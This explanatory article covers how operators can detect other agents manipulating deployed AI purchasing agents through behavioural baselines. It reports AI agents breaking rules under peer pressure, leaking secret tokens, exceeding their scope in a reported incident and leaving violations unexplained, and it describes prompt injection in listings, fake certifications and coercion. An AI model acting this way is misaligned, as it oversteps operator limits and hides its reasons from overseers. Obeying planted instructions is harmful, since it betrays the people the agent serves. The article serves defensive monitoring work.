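# Detecting manipulation of deployed AI agents by other AI agents using behavioural baselines

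## What manipulation between AI agents is, and what a behavioural baseline is

An AI agent is a computer system, built around a large language model, that works towards a goal by choosing its own next steps and carrying them out with software tools. Some agents now buy, negotiate and answer enquiries for people or companies, and some of the text they read comes from other agents. A seller's agent whose task is to win an order has a reason to influence what the buyer's agent decides. The buyer's side can look for interference by keeping a description of how its agent normally behaves and checking for departures from it. Computer security researchers developed this method in the 1980s and 1990s and soon found several weaknesses in it.

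A firm that repairs pumps might use an agent to order spare parts. An employee tells the agent that the workshop needs forty shaft seals by Friday. The agent searches an online marketplace, writes to several sellers' agents, compares their offers, places an order and pays. The firm is the agent's *operator*, the person or organisation that runs a deployed agent and is responsible for what it does. Each seller's agent is a *counterpart*, an agent that the deployed agent deals with but someone else runs. If the firm has a stock-keeping agent and an invoicing agent working in the same system, those are the purchasing agent's *peers*.

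*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market of this kind, with restaurants and contractors in place of the pump firm's parts suppliers. An agent can take five actions: search the catalogue, send a text message, send an order proposal, pay, and fetch new messages. The buyer's agent does not initially know which business can fill the order or at what price, and the seller's agent does not know the customer's budget, so the two have to talk. The buyer's agent learns the price through the same channel that could bring it false information, so its operator cannot protect it by closing that channel.

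### How another agent's words get in

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, a system for spotting abnormal tool use, write an agent's next action as a function of three things:

a_t = π(h_t, G, T)

Here h_t is the history of the agent's actions and their results up to step t, G is the objective, T is the set of tools the agent can call, and π is its policy, the rule (in practice mostly the language model) that uses the other three to make a choice. A counterpart normally has no access to the objective or the model, but it can put text into the history or the tool descriptions.

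Messages, offers and listings go directly into the history. A listing reaches every buyer's agent that searches the catalogue, before any conversation begins.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents as an open standard for two-way connections between AI applications and data sources. Anthropic has since given MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a subsidiary of the Linux Foundation, according to TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*. Under MCP, a *server* offers tools and a *client* on the agent's side calls them. For each tool, the server supplies a name, a description written by whoever runs the server, and a specification of the inputs. The agent relies on the description to decide whether and how to use the tool.

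Servers can also attach annotations to their tools, such as a label for a tool that only reads data. A March post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project recalls a question from the original design discussion that still applies: what use is a hint if the client cannot trust it? Many servers ship without these annotations. The post advises treating anything that counts as external for a tool as a possible source of untrusted text. This applies to trustworthy tools too, since the marketplace's own search tool may work perfectly and still return text that sellers wrote.

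Peers may also reach an agent through a shared board, where agents post notes and tasks for one another, or a shared memory, which they write to in one task and consult in another. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a document that an agent picks up in a routine web search, which corrupts its long-term memory and influences its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session. Chu claims that neither the planting nor the later effect shows a detectable anomaly. That seems too strong as a general rule, since the behaviour did change, but a monitor that looks at one session at a time could miss such an attack.

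The operator works with the *trace*, the ordered record of an agent's tool calls and messages, with their inputs and results, in one task. Liu and colleagues collect the tool calls at a gateway, a relay between the agent and its tools, so they need no access to the agent's prompts or internal reasoning. The July 2026 version of MCP makes part of this easier because each request now carries the tool's name in a header, which a gateway can read without opening the body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The same version removed protocol-level sessions, so each request is sent independently, and an operator that wants the full trace of one purchase has to link the calls itself. It also has to open the bodies, because the header doesn't include what a seller's agent wrote.

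The operator also cannot assume that the protocol establishes who wrote a given message. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists messaging for agents and agent identity among the priorities for coming versions, which suggests that the protocol's lead maintainers consider neither finished.

### A lower price, a false certificate, a planted instruction

Suppose the purchasing agent has bought its seals from the same supplier for months, and this week it orders from a rival.

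The rival may have changed the purchasing agent's decision by cutting its price by a tenth, and nobody at the firm would complain about that. Or the rival's agent may have claimed a safety certificate that does not exist. The firm had told its purchasing agent to give weight to certificates, so the agent reasoned soundly from a false premise. Or the rival may have put a sentence in its listing telling any agent that reads it to treat this seller as already approved. This is *prompt injection*, which is text placed in material an agent reads that the agent then treats as an instruction.

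*Manipulation* means changing an agent's decisions by deception, pressure or planted instructions, against the interest of the person it acts for. The invented certificate and the planted sentence are manipulation, but the price cut is not. All three end in the same order to the same rival. The price cut and the invented certificate may even produce the same sequence of tool calls, with a search, three messages, an order and a payment. The tool calls don't show whether a certificate exists in some registry, which is the difference between the two cases. The planted sentence might leave more evidence if it leads the agent to skip its usual comparison of offers. If it only changes the final choice, it might leave no more than the other two.

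The definition has borderline cases. A message that only two boxes remain is useful information if it is true, but deceptive pressure if it is false. A seller that plants an instruction but also has the best offer has arguably not acted against the buyer's interest, though any operator would want to know about the instruction.

An agent's behaviour can also change when nobody is manipulating it. Liu and colleagues distinguish tool responses crafted to steer the agent from responses that are merely wrong, such as a medical triage tool sending a patient with a cough to psychiatry. They also count the user as a source of abnormal behaviour, since a user may ask for something outside the agent's intended scope. In the simulated market, Bansal and colleagues found that agents favoured the first proposal so strongly that answering fast brought a 10- to 30-fold advantage over offering better quality.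 A seller may therefore win many orders by renting a faster server, without deceiving anyone.

So a change in behaviour is evidence only that something changed, not that the agent was manipulated. The operator next has to find the input responsible. It might use a *replay test*, which reruns a recorded decision with one input removed or neutralised to see whether that input caused the choice. Someone then has to judge whether the input was fair, because the test would identify the price cut just as readily as the false certificate.

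### Looking for the unusual instead of the known

A *behavioural baseline* is a description of an agent's normal behaviour, learned from past or test traces. The operator compares new behaviour against it. For the purchasing agent, the baseline might include how many sellers the agent usually contacts, the order in which it calls its tools, and how far above the lowest offer it tends to pay. The *reference window* is the set of past observations the operator uses to calculate the baseline, such as the last three months of orders.

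*Anomaly detection* flags whatever departs from such a description. The older and more familiar alternative, which security researchers call misuse detection, looks for matches to a list of known attacks. In the three cases, a list of known injection phrases might catch the planted sentence. It would miss the certificate, because honest sellers write the same claim every day, and it would correctly ignore the price cut. An anomaly detector could flag any of the three, including the price cut, because it responds to the departure and has no information about the reason. It could also miss all three if the agent changes suppliers often enough that a switch looks normal.

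The anomaly approach began with audit logs. *A Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter on intrusion detection, starts its timeline in 1980 with a technical report by James P. Anderson, who proposed that audit records could reveal misuse of a computer. In 1985 the US Navy funded the research institute SRI to build a prototype called IDES, which combined statistical profiles with fixed rules. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* followed, and its journal version (Denning, 1987) is based on the hypothesis that security violations show up as abnormal patterns of use in a system's audit records. The model uses measurements and statistical models to profile how each *subject* (a user, for example) behaves towards each *object* (a file, for example), and it has rules for learning the profile and detecting departures from it. It doesn't assume any particular type of intrusion. The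 same scheme would need little change if the subject were the purchasing agent and the object were the payment tool or a given seller.

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, turned from the habits of users to the habits of programs. They watched system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system, for instance to open or read a file. A complete run of a program rarely repeats exactly, but they noticed that the order of calls over short stretches hardly varies. Their method slides a small window along a normal trace and records, for each call, which calls follow it one, two and three places later. Their worked example is this sequence:

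open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

The database built from this sequence records that *open* can be followed by *read* or *getrlimit* one place later, *mmap* two places later, and *mmap* or *close* three places later. It has similar entries for the other calls. Replacing the fourth call, *mmap*, with another *open* produces four pairs that are not in the database, out of a possible 18 for a sequence of this length, which is a mismatch rate of 22 per cent.

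For a real test they used *sendmail*, a mail program with a record of security holes. They wrote 112 messages to exercise as many normal variations as they could think of. These produced over 1.5 million system calls but, with a window of six, a database of only about 1,500 entries. With the same window, one successful attack on *sendmail* produced 4.1 per cent mismatches, another produced between 1.5 and 4.2 per cent depending on the run, and a third, which abused an old mail alias, produced 0.3 per cent. An innocent fault, in which two accounts forward mail to each other in a loop, produced 1.8 per cent. These figures come from single typical traces, so the exact values should not carry much weight, but the harmless fault looked more abnormal than a real break-in. The price cut causes the same problem for the pump firm.

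Forrest and colleagues expected their method to miss intruders who make only normal calls, such as one who uses another person's account or one who seizes a file just before a program restricts access to it. The method also looks only at the sequence of calls and ignores their parameters. That would be a serious omission for a purchasing agent, because the false certificate changes only one parameter, the seller's name on the purchase order, and leaves the calls and their sequence the same.

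A deeper difference is that an agent's behaviour is less stable than a program's. Forrest and her colleagues had good reason to expect stable behaviour from programs, because most program code is static and the system calls sit at fixed places within it. An agent's next call comes from a language model that reads the whole history so far, so two identical requests for seals may lead the agent through the marketplace by different routes. Like a program, an agent has a limited set of tools, but its freedom in using them is closer to a person's, so its baseline probably has to draw on both Denning's statistical profiles and Forrest's sequences.

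A baseline also depends on where its normal examples come from. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, collected them both by exercising a program artificially and by tracing it in live use. The pump firm could likewise use staged purchases or its real order history. Staged purchases may leave out something that real buying involves, and the real history may already contain a manipulated order, which the baseline would then record as normal. Either kind of example can also go out of date through *drift*, a gradual change in an agent's behaviour from any cause, and the 1996 method did not allow for this.

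### Counting right and wrong alarms

Forrest and colleagues reported mismatch percentages, but a working monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. They discussed that choice only in general terms, saying that too narrow a definition of normal causes many false alarms and too broad a definition tolerates behaviour it should not. Four quantities make this tradeoff precise. In all four, a session is one task, which for the pump firm means one purchase from request to payment.

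- The *detection rate* (also called recall) is the share of manipulated sessions that raise an alarm.
- The *false alarm rate* (or false positive rate) is the share of normal sessions that raise an alarm.
- *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct.
- The *base rate* is the share of all sessions that are manipulated.

A monitor's detection rate is easy to confuse with the share of its alarms that are right. A monitor with a detection rate of 90 per cent catches nine in ten manipulated purchases, but that doesn't mean nine in ten of its alarms are right. That share also depends on the false alarm rate and the base rate, which is how often manipulation occurs. When manipulation is rare, nearly every session is normal, so even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. The detection rate also applies only to the manipulations in the test that measured it,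 and an *adaptive manipulator*, which changes its behaviour in response to the monitor, may use different ones.

All four also depend on someone having sorted the sessions into manipulated and normal. By the definition above, the week the rival cut its price is normal. If the monitor flags that order, the alarm counts as false, even though it correctly detected that the agent did something new.

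## How far agents change their behaviour under another agent's influence

A monitor can detect manipulation only if the manipulation changes something the monitor records. The detection rate therefore depends on how much another agent's words change what the deployed agent does. Researchers measure this by running the same task many times with a source of influence and many times without it (the *control condition*), then comparing how often the agent makes a given choice. The differences range from almost nothing to a near-complete reversal, and a few are in the opposite direction from what the influencer wanted.

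### Sellers' agents in simulated markets

Bansal and colleagues ran the tests closest to the pump firm's situation, in their simulated market of restaurants and contractors. A business either described itself honestly, as the control condition, or used one of five manipulations. It could claim invented awards and certificates, make up reviews and customer numbers, or warn that its competitors were unsafe. It could also plant an instruction in its description, either a plain order to choose this business every time or a fake emergency notice telling customers' agents to avoid named competitors. Bansal and colleagues counted how many of three possible payments the manipulating business received, and averaged the count over five runs.

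Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any of the five tactics. The average usually stayed below one payment for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Gemini's was 1.6 under the fake emergency notice in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were far more vulnerable. Planted instructions often redirected all their payments to the manipulator, and the older tricks of false credentials and invented popularity also won extra payments, especially from the two open models. Another open model, Qwen3-14B, paid manipulators very little, but only because it rarely managed to pay anyone.

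In this test, an operator running Sonnet 4.5 would have had almost nothing to detect, while one running GPT-4o might have seen every order go to a single business. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their individual scores are probably of limited use now. The wide spread between models is more likely to last, and it also appears in the experiments with 2026 models.

Sonnet 4.5 was much more easily swayed by the order in which proposals arrived. Every model favoured the first proposal, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o chose it every time in some conditions, so they never waited to compare a second offer. GPT-4.1 spread its choices most evenly, but in the contractor market it still took the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third only 13.3 per cent. Because this bias is part of the agents' normal behaviour, a seller who exploited it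 might not cause any deviation from the baseline.

The marketplace itself can also change how well an agent buys. In a test without manipulation, when the search tool returned a hundred results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. An experimenter can hold the number of results fixed while changing a seller's description, but an operator comparing this month's orders with last month's usually cannot, and could mistake the effects of a redesigned search page for an attack.

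Bansal and colleagues wrote the false descriptions themselves, whereas in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) the sellers' agents decided whether to deceive, with no instruction to cheat. GPT-4o played every buyer and seller. In each round, a seller chose its product's true quality and the quality to advertise, and a buyer saw only the advertised quality, the price and the seller's ratings. The platform fixed the prices. An honest sale earned the seller $4 for a high-quality product and $1 for a low-quality one. Selling a low-quality product as high-quality earned the seller $6 and left the buyer $4 worse off.

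When ratings were the only restraint, the sellers cheated in an average of 45.8 out of 357 sales per run, about 13 per cent. Lei and colleagues then added a *warrant*, a deposit that a seller could attach to its claim about quality. The deposit for a claim of high quality was $8, which the seller lost if a buyer paid $1 to challenge the claim and it proved false. Cheating under a warrant therefore earns an average of 6 − 8p dollars, where p is the probability of a successful challenge, and it pays less than honest high-quality selling once p exceeds a quarter. With warrants, false sales fell to an average of 14 out of 461.6 per run, about 3 per cent.

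This experiment compares two sets of market rules, so it doesn't measure how far deception moved any buyer's choices. It does show how much the base rate of cheating can vary, since the same model in the same role cheated about four times as often under one set of rules as under the other. Even with ratings alone, the number of false sales varied widely between the five runs, with a standard deviation of 21.5. When asked about their plans before acting, all the sellers said they would exploit the final rounds, when a bad rating could no longer lose them business. An operator who estimates the base rate in one marketplace or month has weak grounds for assuming it holds in another.

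### Persuasion, deception and threats

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways one agent can influence another. In *persuasion*, the influencer offers arguments or framings that the target adopts. In *deception*, it supplies false premises, and in *coercion*, it threatens or imposes penalties. An honest argument is not manipulation, but in most of these tests the influencer pushed for something the target had good reason to refuse.

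In three of the five test environments, a reviewing agent must approve or reject a plan for handling personal data, code with a security flaw, or a draft research report. Each of these submissions gives the reviewer grounds for rejection. In another environment, two personal assistants negotiate a meeting time for their users. In the last, two research agents share a forum, and one tries to draw the other into an unproductive line of work.

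The influencing agent received an instruction to persuade, deceive or coerce, and in the control runs it had no such instruction. For coercion it also had tools that could impose costs on the reviewer or put a named human at risk. For each pair of models, Smith and colleagues estimated the effect on the reviewer with a regression:

y = β₀ + τT + α_f + ε

Here y is 1 if the reviewer approves and 0 if it rejects, and T is 1 if the requester had the instruction and 0 if not. β₀ is the starting level of approval, α_f accounts for differences between scenarios, and ε is random variation. The main quantity of interest, τ, is the change in the probability of approval. Smith and colleagues calculated τ for all runs, then for only the runs where the requester actually tried the assigned method and followed its instructions.

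The table pools the three review environments in its middle columns and gives the outcomes of the meeting negotiations in the last two.

| Instruction | Change in approvals, all runs | Change in approvals, genuine attempts | Influencer's preferred slot | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | +18.9 points | +17.7 points | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | +31.2 points | +35.5 points | 69.7% | 13.4% |
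| Coerce | +5.7 points | +15.0 points | 53.5% | 44.7% |

In the control negotiations, the influencing assistant got its preferred slot 2.7 per cent of the time. The two estimates for coercion differ mainly because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce in 95 per cent of its runs. An alternative calculation by Smith and colleagues, which does not single out the runs with genuine attempts, suggests that the higher figure overstates the effect of threats.

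Some of the increase in approvals may come from persistence alone. A control run ended at the reviewer's first decision, while an influence run could continue after a rejection, up to eight turns, so the reviewer had more chances to approve. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this. A control in which the requester simply asked again would have separated the effect of the method from that of repetition.

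The three methods also overlapped. Agents instructed to persuade were told not to make things up, yet 57 per cent of the persuasion runs in the review environments contained a false claim, compared with 3.5 per cent of control runs. In code review, many approvals were based on the requester's statements about how the software would run, such as what traffic would reach it. The requester had no way of knowing these things, but the reviewer repeated them as fact. Smith and colleagues did not count these statements as false because the documents neither confirmed nor contradicted them. A monitor that checks messages against reference documents would presumably not flag them either.

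When a reviewer rejected a request after a threat, it named the coercion 80 per cent of the time, and 77 per cent of the time it said that the threat had no bearing on its assessment. When reviewers approved a request, they sometimes mentioned the threat, but none of the 71 sentences that did so gave it as a reason for approving. Kimi K2.6 made threats in 98 per cent of its coercion runs and Claude Opus 4.6 almost never did, yet both won approval 18 per cent of the time. Perhaps only the arguments that accompanied the threats influenced the reviewers. Smith and colleagues offer another explanation, in which the arguments let a reviewer give in to a threat without appearing to back down. We can't tell which is right from the messages alone.

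The size of the effect depended heavily on which models were paired. In the shared research forum, an agent told to redirect its colleague raised the rate of major changes in direction by 21 points on average. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both sides, the increase was over 62 points, while GPT-5.4 and several others had small effects or none distinguishable from chance. A few pairings in the review environments showed the opposite effect, with fewer approvals under influence than without it.

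An agent's rank may also affect how easily it is influenced. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes a study that cast language models as principals and teachers, or managers and employees. Agents in the junior roles gave in to persuasion more readily and complied more often when a superior asked for something unsafe. The reviewers in Smith and colleagues' tests were senior, so an agent that takes orders from the manipulator might give in more often than those reviewers did.

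### Disagreement and example among peers

Agents that work side by side influence one another even when no one intends harm. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) measured this influence with a two-round test in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*. A *judge* agent classifies a short text, for instance as sarcastic or literal, and a peer independently does the same. If they disagree, the judge reads the peer's answer and explanation alongside its own, then classifies the text again.

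Each round ran ten times per text, so that a judge's answers could be expressed as probabilities. If a judge called a text sarcastic in one run out of ten when alone, and in eight out of ten after reading a peer's view that it was sarcastic, the shift would be 0.7. The published influence score summarises these shifts on a scale from 0 to 1, correcting for random variation and for each model's tendency to favour one label.

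Across seven open models and three tasks, most scores for pairs of the larger models exceeded 0.5. A judge that reconsiders a poor answer has done nothing wrong, so these scores measure general susceptibility to influence and are only weak evidence of manipulation. The standard deviation of average scores was 0.19 across judges and 0.10 across peers, so the choice of judge made more difference than the choice of peer.

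Judges that were consistent when working alone could still be easily influenced. On the sarcasm task, Gemma 27B gave the same label in all ten runs for about 98 per cent of texts, yet its influence score as a judge was 0.89. GPT-OSS 20B gave mixed labels to 58 per cent of the texts and had the lowest score of any judge, 0.28. Some judges also moved away from the peer's answer and became more committed to their own first answer. This backfiring occurred in about 15 per cent of exchanges on the sarcasm task, and in more than 40 per cent for some combinations of models.

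The security vendor Check Point tested whether peers could lead an agent to break a rule. In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, its research engineer Viljami Laurmaa describes a finance-team agent that had to write a report. The file it needed was in a folder it had been told not to open, so the correct course was to report the obstacle and ask for help. Before every step, the agent read a shared board with updates from ten teammates. Check Point had scripted all the teammates' messages, which let it repeat each condition hundreds of times and change one thing at a time.

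Direct argument made the agent less likely to open the folder. It did so in 33 per cent of control runs, but in 11 per cent when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, 9 per cent when they argued that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and 17 per cent when one of them asked it to do so in return for earlier help.

Teammates' example was far more effective than open advocacy. In another set of runs, teammates first agreed to respect the rule, then later reported that they had reconsidered and opened the file, without giving reasons or asking for anything. The rate of rule-breaking was 44 per cent when no teammate changed course, 74 per cent when four did, and 98 per cent when eight did. Laurmaa suggests that a reversal after initial agreement looks like a sign of new information, while open advocacy is easier to recognise as pressure. The results fit this explanation,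 but the test doesn't establish it.

In more than 400 violations that followed a teammate's reversal, the agent never cited a teammate as its reason. It gave no explanation in about 90 per cent of them, and in the rest it cited an unverified message claiming that the restriction no longer applied. If a teammate sent that message, the agent did in a sense mention a peer, but it still left out what the other teammates had done.

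These figures call for some caution because Laurmaa's article doesn't name the model and ends by promoting a Check Point product that addresses the problem it describes. The company also adjusted the scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time to begin with, which leaves the most room for influence in either direction. *「AIは仲間がルールを破ると自分も破る」 違反率98％の実験結果が人間過ぎた*, in the Japanese technology publication @IT, notes that the test used one model in one controlled scenario, so the 98 per cent rate should not be expected elsewhere.

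A 2026 test of nine models found smaller effects from open pressure. Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* describes coding agents that held a secret access token and had to fix a fault in a pricing service. On a forum, 24 other agents offered to help if the agent posted the token and ran an installation script. Over 181 trials, the agents posted the token 15 per cent of the time and ran the script 24 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent and 0 per cent on an ordinary help forum. According to AE Studio's chief scientist, Diogo de Lucena, most of the leaked tokens came from DeepSeek and GLM-5.3 models. The comparison doesn't show whether 24 agents had more influence than one would have, because the test introduced the demand and the group of agents together.

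Peer influence also appears in the records of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to work independently found one another on a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. In one message, which Laurmaa quotes, an agent noted that the action was outside its intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." However, there was no control condition, so nobody can tell whether the agent would have stopped without its peers.

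### What a monitor could see of these effects

A large effect in an experiment may be hard to recognise in a single session. How strongly an action points to influence depends on the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the action under influence divided by its probability without it. The ratio is 98/44, or about 2.2, for Check Point's agent with eight reversing teammates, and 15/2, or 7.5, for posting the token in AE Studio's test. Check Point's effect is about four times larger in percentage points (54 against 13), but a leaked token is stronger evidence because agents rarely leak one without pressure. An operator would do well to start with actions that are rare in its agent's normal record, even if influence makes them only somewhat more common.

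An average score can hide a change in behaviour. In the meeting negotiations of Smith and colleagues, the influencing assistant scored 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one and 0 for a costly slot or no deal. Persuasion raised the share of preferred slots from 2.7 to 36.3 per cent, but more negotiations also ended without a deal, so the average score barely changed. A monitor could have detected the effect by counting each kind of outcome, but not by tracking only the average. For a purchasing agent, a rise in negotiations that end without an order could be the main visible sign of pressure that the agent is resisting.

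Rule violations can also fall while someone is trying to manipulate an agent. Check Point's agent broke its rule less often when teammates urged it to break the rule. A monitor that raises an alarm only when violations increase would have recorded this as an improvement, even though someone was trying to influence the agent and might have succeeded by another method. The operator can set the monitor to flag unusual decreases too, but will then have more alarms to investigate.

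A consistent record makes a departure easier to spot, but the results for Gemma 27B suggest that consistency does not guarantee that an agent will resist influence. An operator who wants to know how far its agent can be influenced has to test it, preferably against the kinds of counterpart and peer it will meet, and test it again after changing the model. Changing the test can also affect the results. The control rate in Check Point's scenario was 33 per cent in one series of runs and 44 per cent in another, with no reversals in either.

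An agent's own explanation is poor evidence of why its behaviour changed. Check Point's agent usually gave no explanation, and Smith and colleagues' reviewers never gave a threat as the reason. In both cases, the experimenters got their findings by comparing runs, as a replay test does. An operator can make that comparison later only if the trace records what the agent read as well as what it did. Laurmaa recommends keeping every message that each agent received before it acted, in order of arrival.

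## Building a profile of normal tool use

To build a baseline from a complete log of what an agent read and did, the operator has to choose which parts of the log to compare, measure how much they vary when nobody is interfering, and condense many traces into a profile that a new trace either fits or doesn't. Several research teams have built systems that do this for agents that use tools. Their detection rates often exceed 90 per cent, but each team tested on different kinds of attack.

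### What the operator can record

| Signal | Example from the pump firm | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names and their order | Search, message, order, pay | The operator, at a gateway between the agent and its tools |
| Arguments | Part number, quantity, price | The operator, if its gateway may open the requests |
| Recipients | The seller that receives a message or payment | The operator, from the arguments; it also needs a list of known contacts to tell which recipients are new |
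| Results | Listings that the search tool returns | The operator at its gateway, and whoever runs the tool |
| Message text | Offers and claims from a seller's agent | The operator, the counterpart and usually the marketplace |
| Stated reasoning | The agent's notes on why it chose a seller | The operator if it built the agent, but often not if it rents a finished one |
| Model internals | Activations and attention weights | Whoever runs the language model itself |

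Tool names, their order and simple quantities such as reply length are *metadata*. Arguments, results and messages are *content*, and privacy rules may stop an operator from inspecting them.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) describes MindGuard, a detector that uses a language model's attention weights. The model computes these numbers while producing its answer, and they reflect how heavily it draws on each part of its input. MindGuard's reported average precision was 94 to 99 per cent on poisoned tools. A firm that rents its model over the internet normally receives only text, so it couldn't use this method.

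The operator also cannot see the counterpart's instructions, reasoning or other conversations. A seller's agent that falsely tells twenty buyers there are only two boxes left looks the same to each buyer as one that is telling the truth.

### Measuring ordinary variation

Before deployment, an operator can measure how much its agent varies by giving it the same task many times. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, call the result a variance floor. They write about military planning, but the procedure would suit a purchasing agent equally well. The tester keeps the model version, configuration, tools and starting memory the same in every run, so that any remaining differences are the agent's own variation. The tester then records the sequence of reasoning steps and tool calls in each run and compares the sequences.

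An agent's actions can vary considerably between runs of the same task. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which question-answering agents produced 2.0 to 4.2 distinct action sequences per ten runs, and inconsistent behaviour predicted failure. The paper proposes separate measures for the sequence of tools, the arguments, the point at which two runs diverge, and the final output. A single consistency score could hide important differences, such as when an agent calls the same tools every time but with different arguments.

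Suppose the pump firm runs its purchase of forty seals ten times in a copy of the marketplace. Seven runs follow one sequence of calls, two follow another, and one follows a third. A standard estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives the chance that the next normal run follows a sequence not yet seen:

P(new sequence) ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of runs and f₁ is the number of sequences that occurred exactly once. The estimate is 1/10, so a monitor that raised an alarm at every unfamiliar sequence would flag about one honest purchase in ten. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, but false alarms become more common with longer tasks, which have more places where two normal runs can differ. Comparing short stretches of a trace, as Forrest and her colleagues did with system calls, reduces false alarms.

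The test can also make the agent look steadier than it will be in use, because sellers and prices stay the same in a copied marketplace but change daily in the real one. An agent that remembers last month's purchases may also buy differently from one that starts fresh. Richard and colleagues therefore want a separate baseline for each class of task and each state of memory. They also warn that a stable success rate can hide unstable behaviour. The pump firm's agent might buy suitable seals every time but consult a very different number of sellers each time, and that number could be the first thing a manipulator changes.

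Measuring the variation first also keeps the operator from reading too much into a small change. Richard and colleagues cite a review of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents, in which seven of the ten reported effects were smaller than the difference between runs.

### How TraceAegis builds and checks a profile

TraceAegis (Liu et al., October 2025) learns from normal traces across many tasks. It assigns each tool to a level, splits the traces into short *execution units*, summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs, and checks new traces against the resulting profile.

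Suppose the pump firm gives its agent two more tools, one that looks up a seller's certificate in a public registry and one that asks a carrier for a delivery date. Leaving messages aside for the moment, two normal purchases might go like this:

search, registry, delivery, order, pay

search, delivery, registry, order, pay

Each tool's starting level is its earliest position in any trace: 1 for search, 2 for registry and delivery, 4 for order and 5 for pay. The procedure then lowers these levels until, in every normal trace, the level either stays the same or rises by one from each call to the next. Order drops to 3 because it follows a tool on level 2, and pay drops to 4. Registry and delivery share level 2, so TraceAegis treats them as interchangeable.

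The second step takes each tool on a shared level separately and joins it to what comes before and after. Both of the traces above produce the same two units:

search → registry → order → pay

search → delivery → order → pay

A purchase now counts as the same behaviour whether the agent checks the certificate or the delivery date first. Without this step, the profile would need a separate entry for every order of the checks.

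In the third step, a language model reads the arguments and results of the calls in each unit, names the main behaviour and writes one set of conditions for each call. It then merges the rules from units with the same sequence of tools, keeping only the conditions that appear in most of them. In Liu and colleagues' clinic example, one trace links knee pain to an orthopaedic referral and another links arm pain to the same referral, so the merged rule accepts either. For the pump firm, the rule for the first unit might be that the part is a seal or gasket, the registry shows a valid certificate, and the agent then orders from that seller.

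TraceAegis first checks whether the steps in a new trace follow a normal order. Suppose an attacker plants a sentence in a listing to make agents believe the seller is already approved, and the purchasing agent goes straight from search to order to pay. The profile has no unit with that sequence, so the trace fails and the operator gets an alarm.

A second trace might contain all the usual calls in the usual order, but the registry returns no record of the seller. The seller's agent says the registry is out of date, and the purchasing agent accepts this and places the order. This trace passes the check for order but fails the check for meaning, because all the purchases used to derive the rule followed a valid certificate.

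The comparison of meaning is fairly lenient. Every set of conditions must match its counterpart in the rule, but two sets match if they share at least one similar item, and extra or missing items are ignored. Some tolerance is necessary because a language model rarely describes two purchases in the same words. This leniency probably also lets some unusual orders through, such as one with the right part and a valid certificate but an odd delivery address.

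Negotiation fits this scheme less well. If an agent sends a message, reads the reply and sends another, the rule that levels never fall forces the two messaging tools onto the same level. The units then separate them, and the profile doesn't record how many rounds of messages an agent normally exchanges or which side writes first. A single odd trace can do more damage. If the agent once searched again after paying, perhaps because the first seller was short of stock, the same rule would put search, payment and everything between them on level 1, leaving little order to check. An operator can avoid this by ending each trace at the payment and starting a new one for the second search.

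Liu and colleagues also designed the profile so that new traces can add relations between tools but never remove them. This keeps rare but legitimate behaviour in the profile as it grows, but it also keeps outdated behaviour. If the pump firm used to allow orders without a registry check and then made the check compulsory, the old units would still count as normal until someone rebuilt the profile from newer traces. A manipulated order in the reference window would stay in the profile in the same way.

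### How well TraceAegis worked

Liu and colleagues built two test scenarios, each with 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal traces. In one, an agent directs patients to hospital departments. In the other, an agent handles purchase requests at a car manufacturer. It sends each request to the equipment or the services division, sorts it by budget, and submits it under the right purchasing method. Half of the abnormal traces contain a sequence of tool calls that never occurs in normal use, because the user made an improper request or a tool returned a malicious response. The other half have a normal sequence of calls but the wrong content. For example, a request for a supplier audit, which is a service, goes to the equipment division.

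Using the language model DeepSeek-V3 to read traces, TraceAegis had a precision of 0.930 and a recall of 0.933 on procurement. Without the profile, the same model had a slightly higher precision, 0.950, but a recall of only 0.757. The profile mostly helped the model find abnormal traces it would otherwise have missed.

These results do not include a false alarm rate, but one can be worked out. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), which compares the tests behind several detectors, puts the share of attacks in this test at about half. The published accuracy fits a test on all 300 abnormal traces and 300 normal ones. DeepSeek-V3 found 280 of the abnormal traces, and its precision of 0.930 means it raised about 301 alarms in total. About 21 of the 300 normal traces (7 per cent) therefore caused false alarms. The last column of the table gives the rate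 calculated this way for all five models that Liu and colleagues tried.

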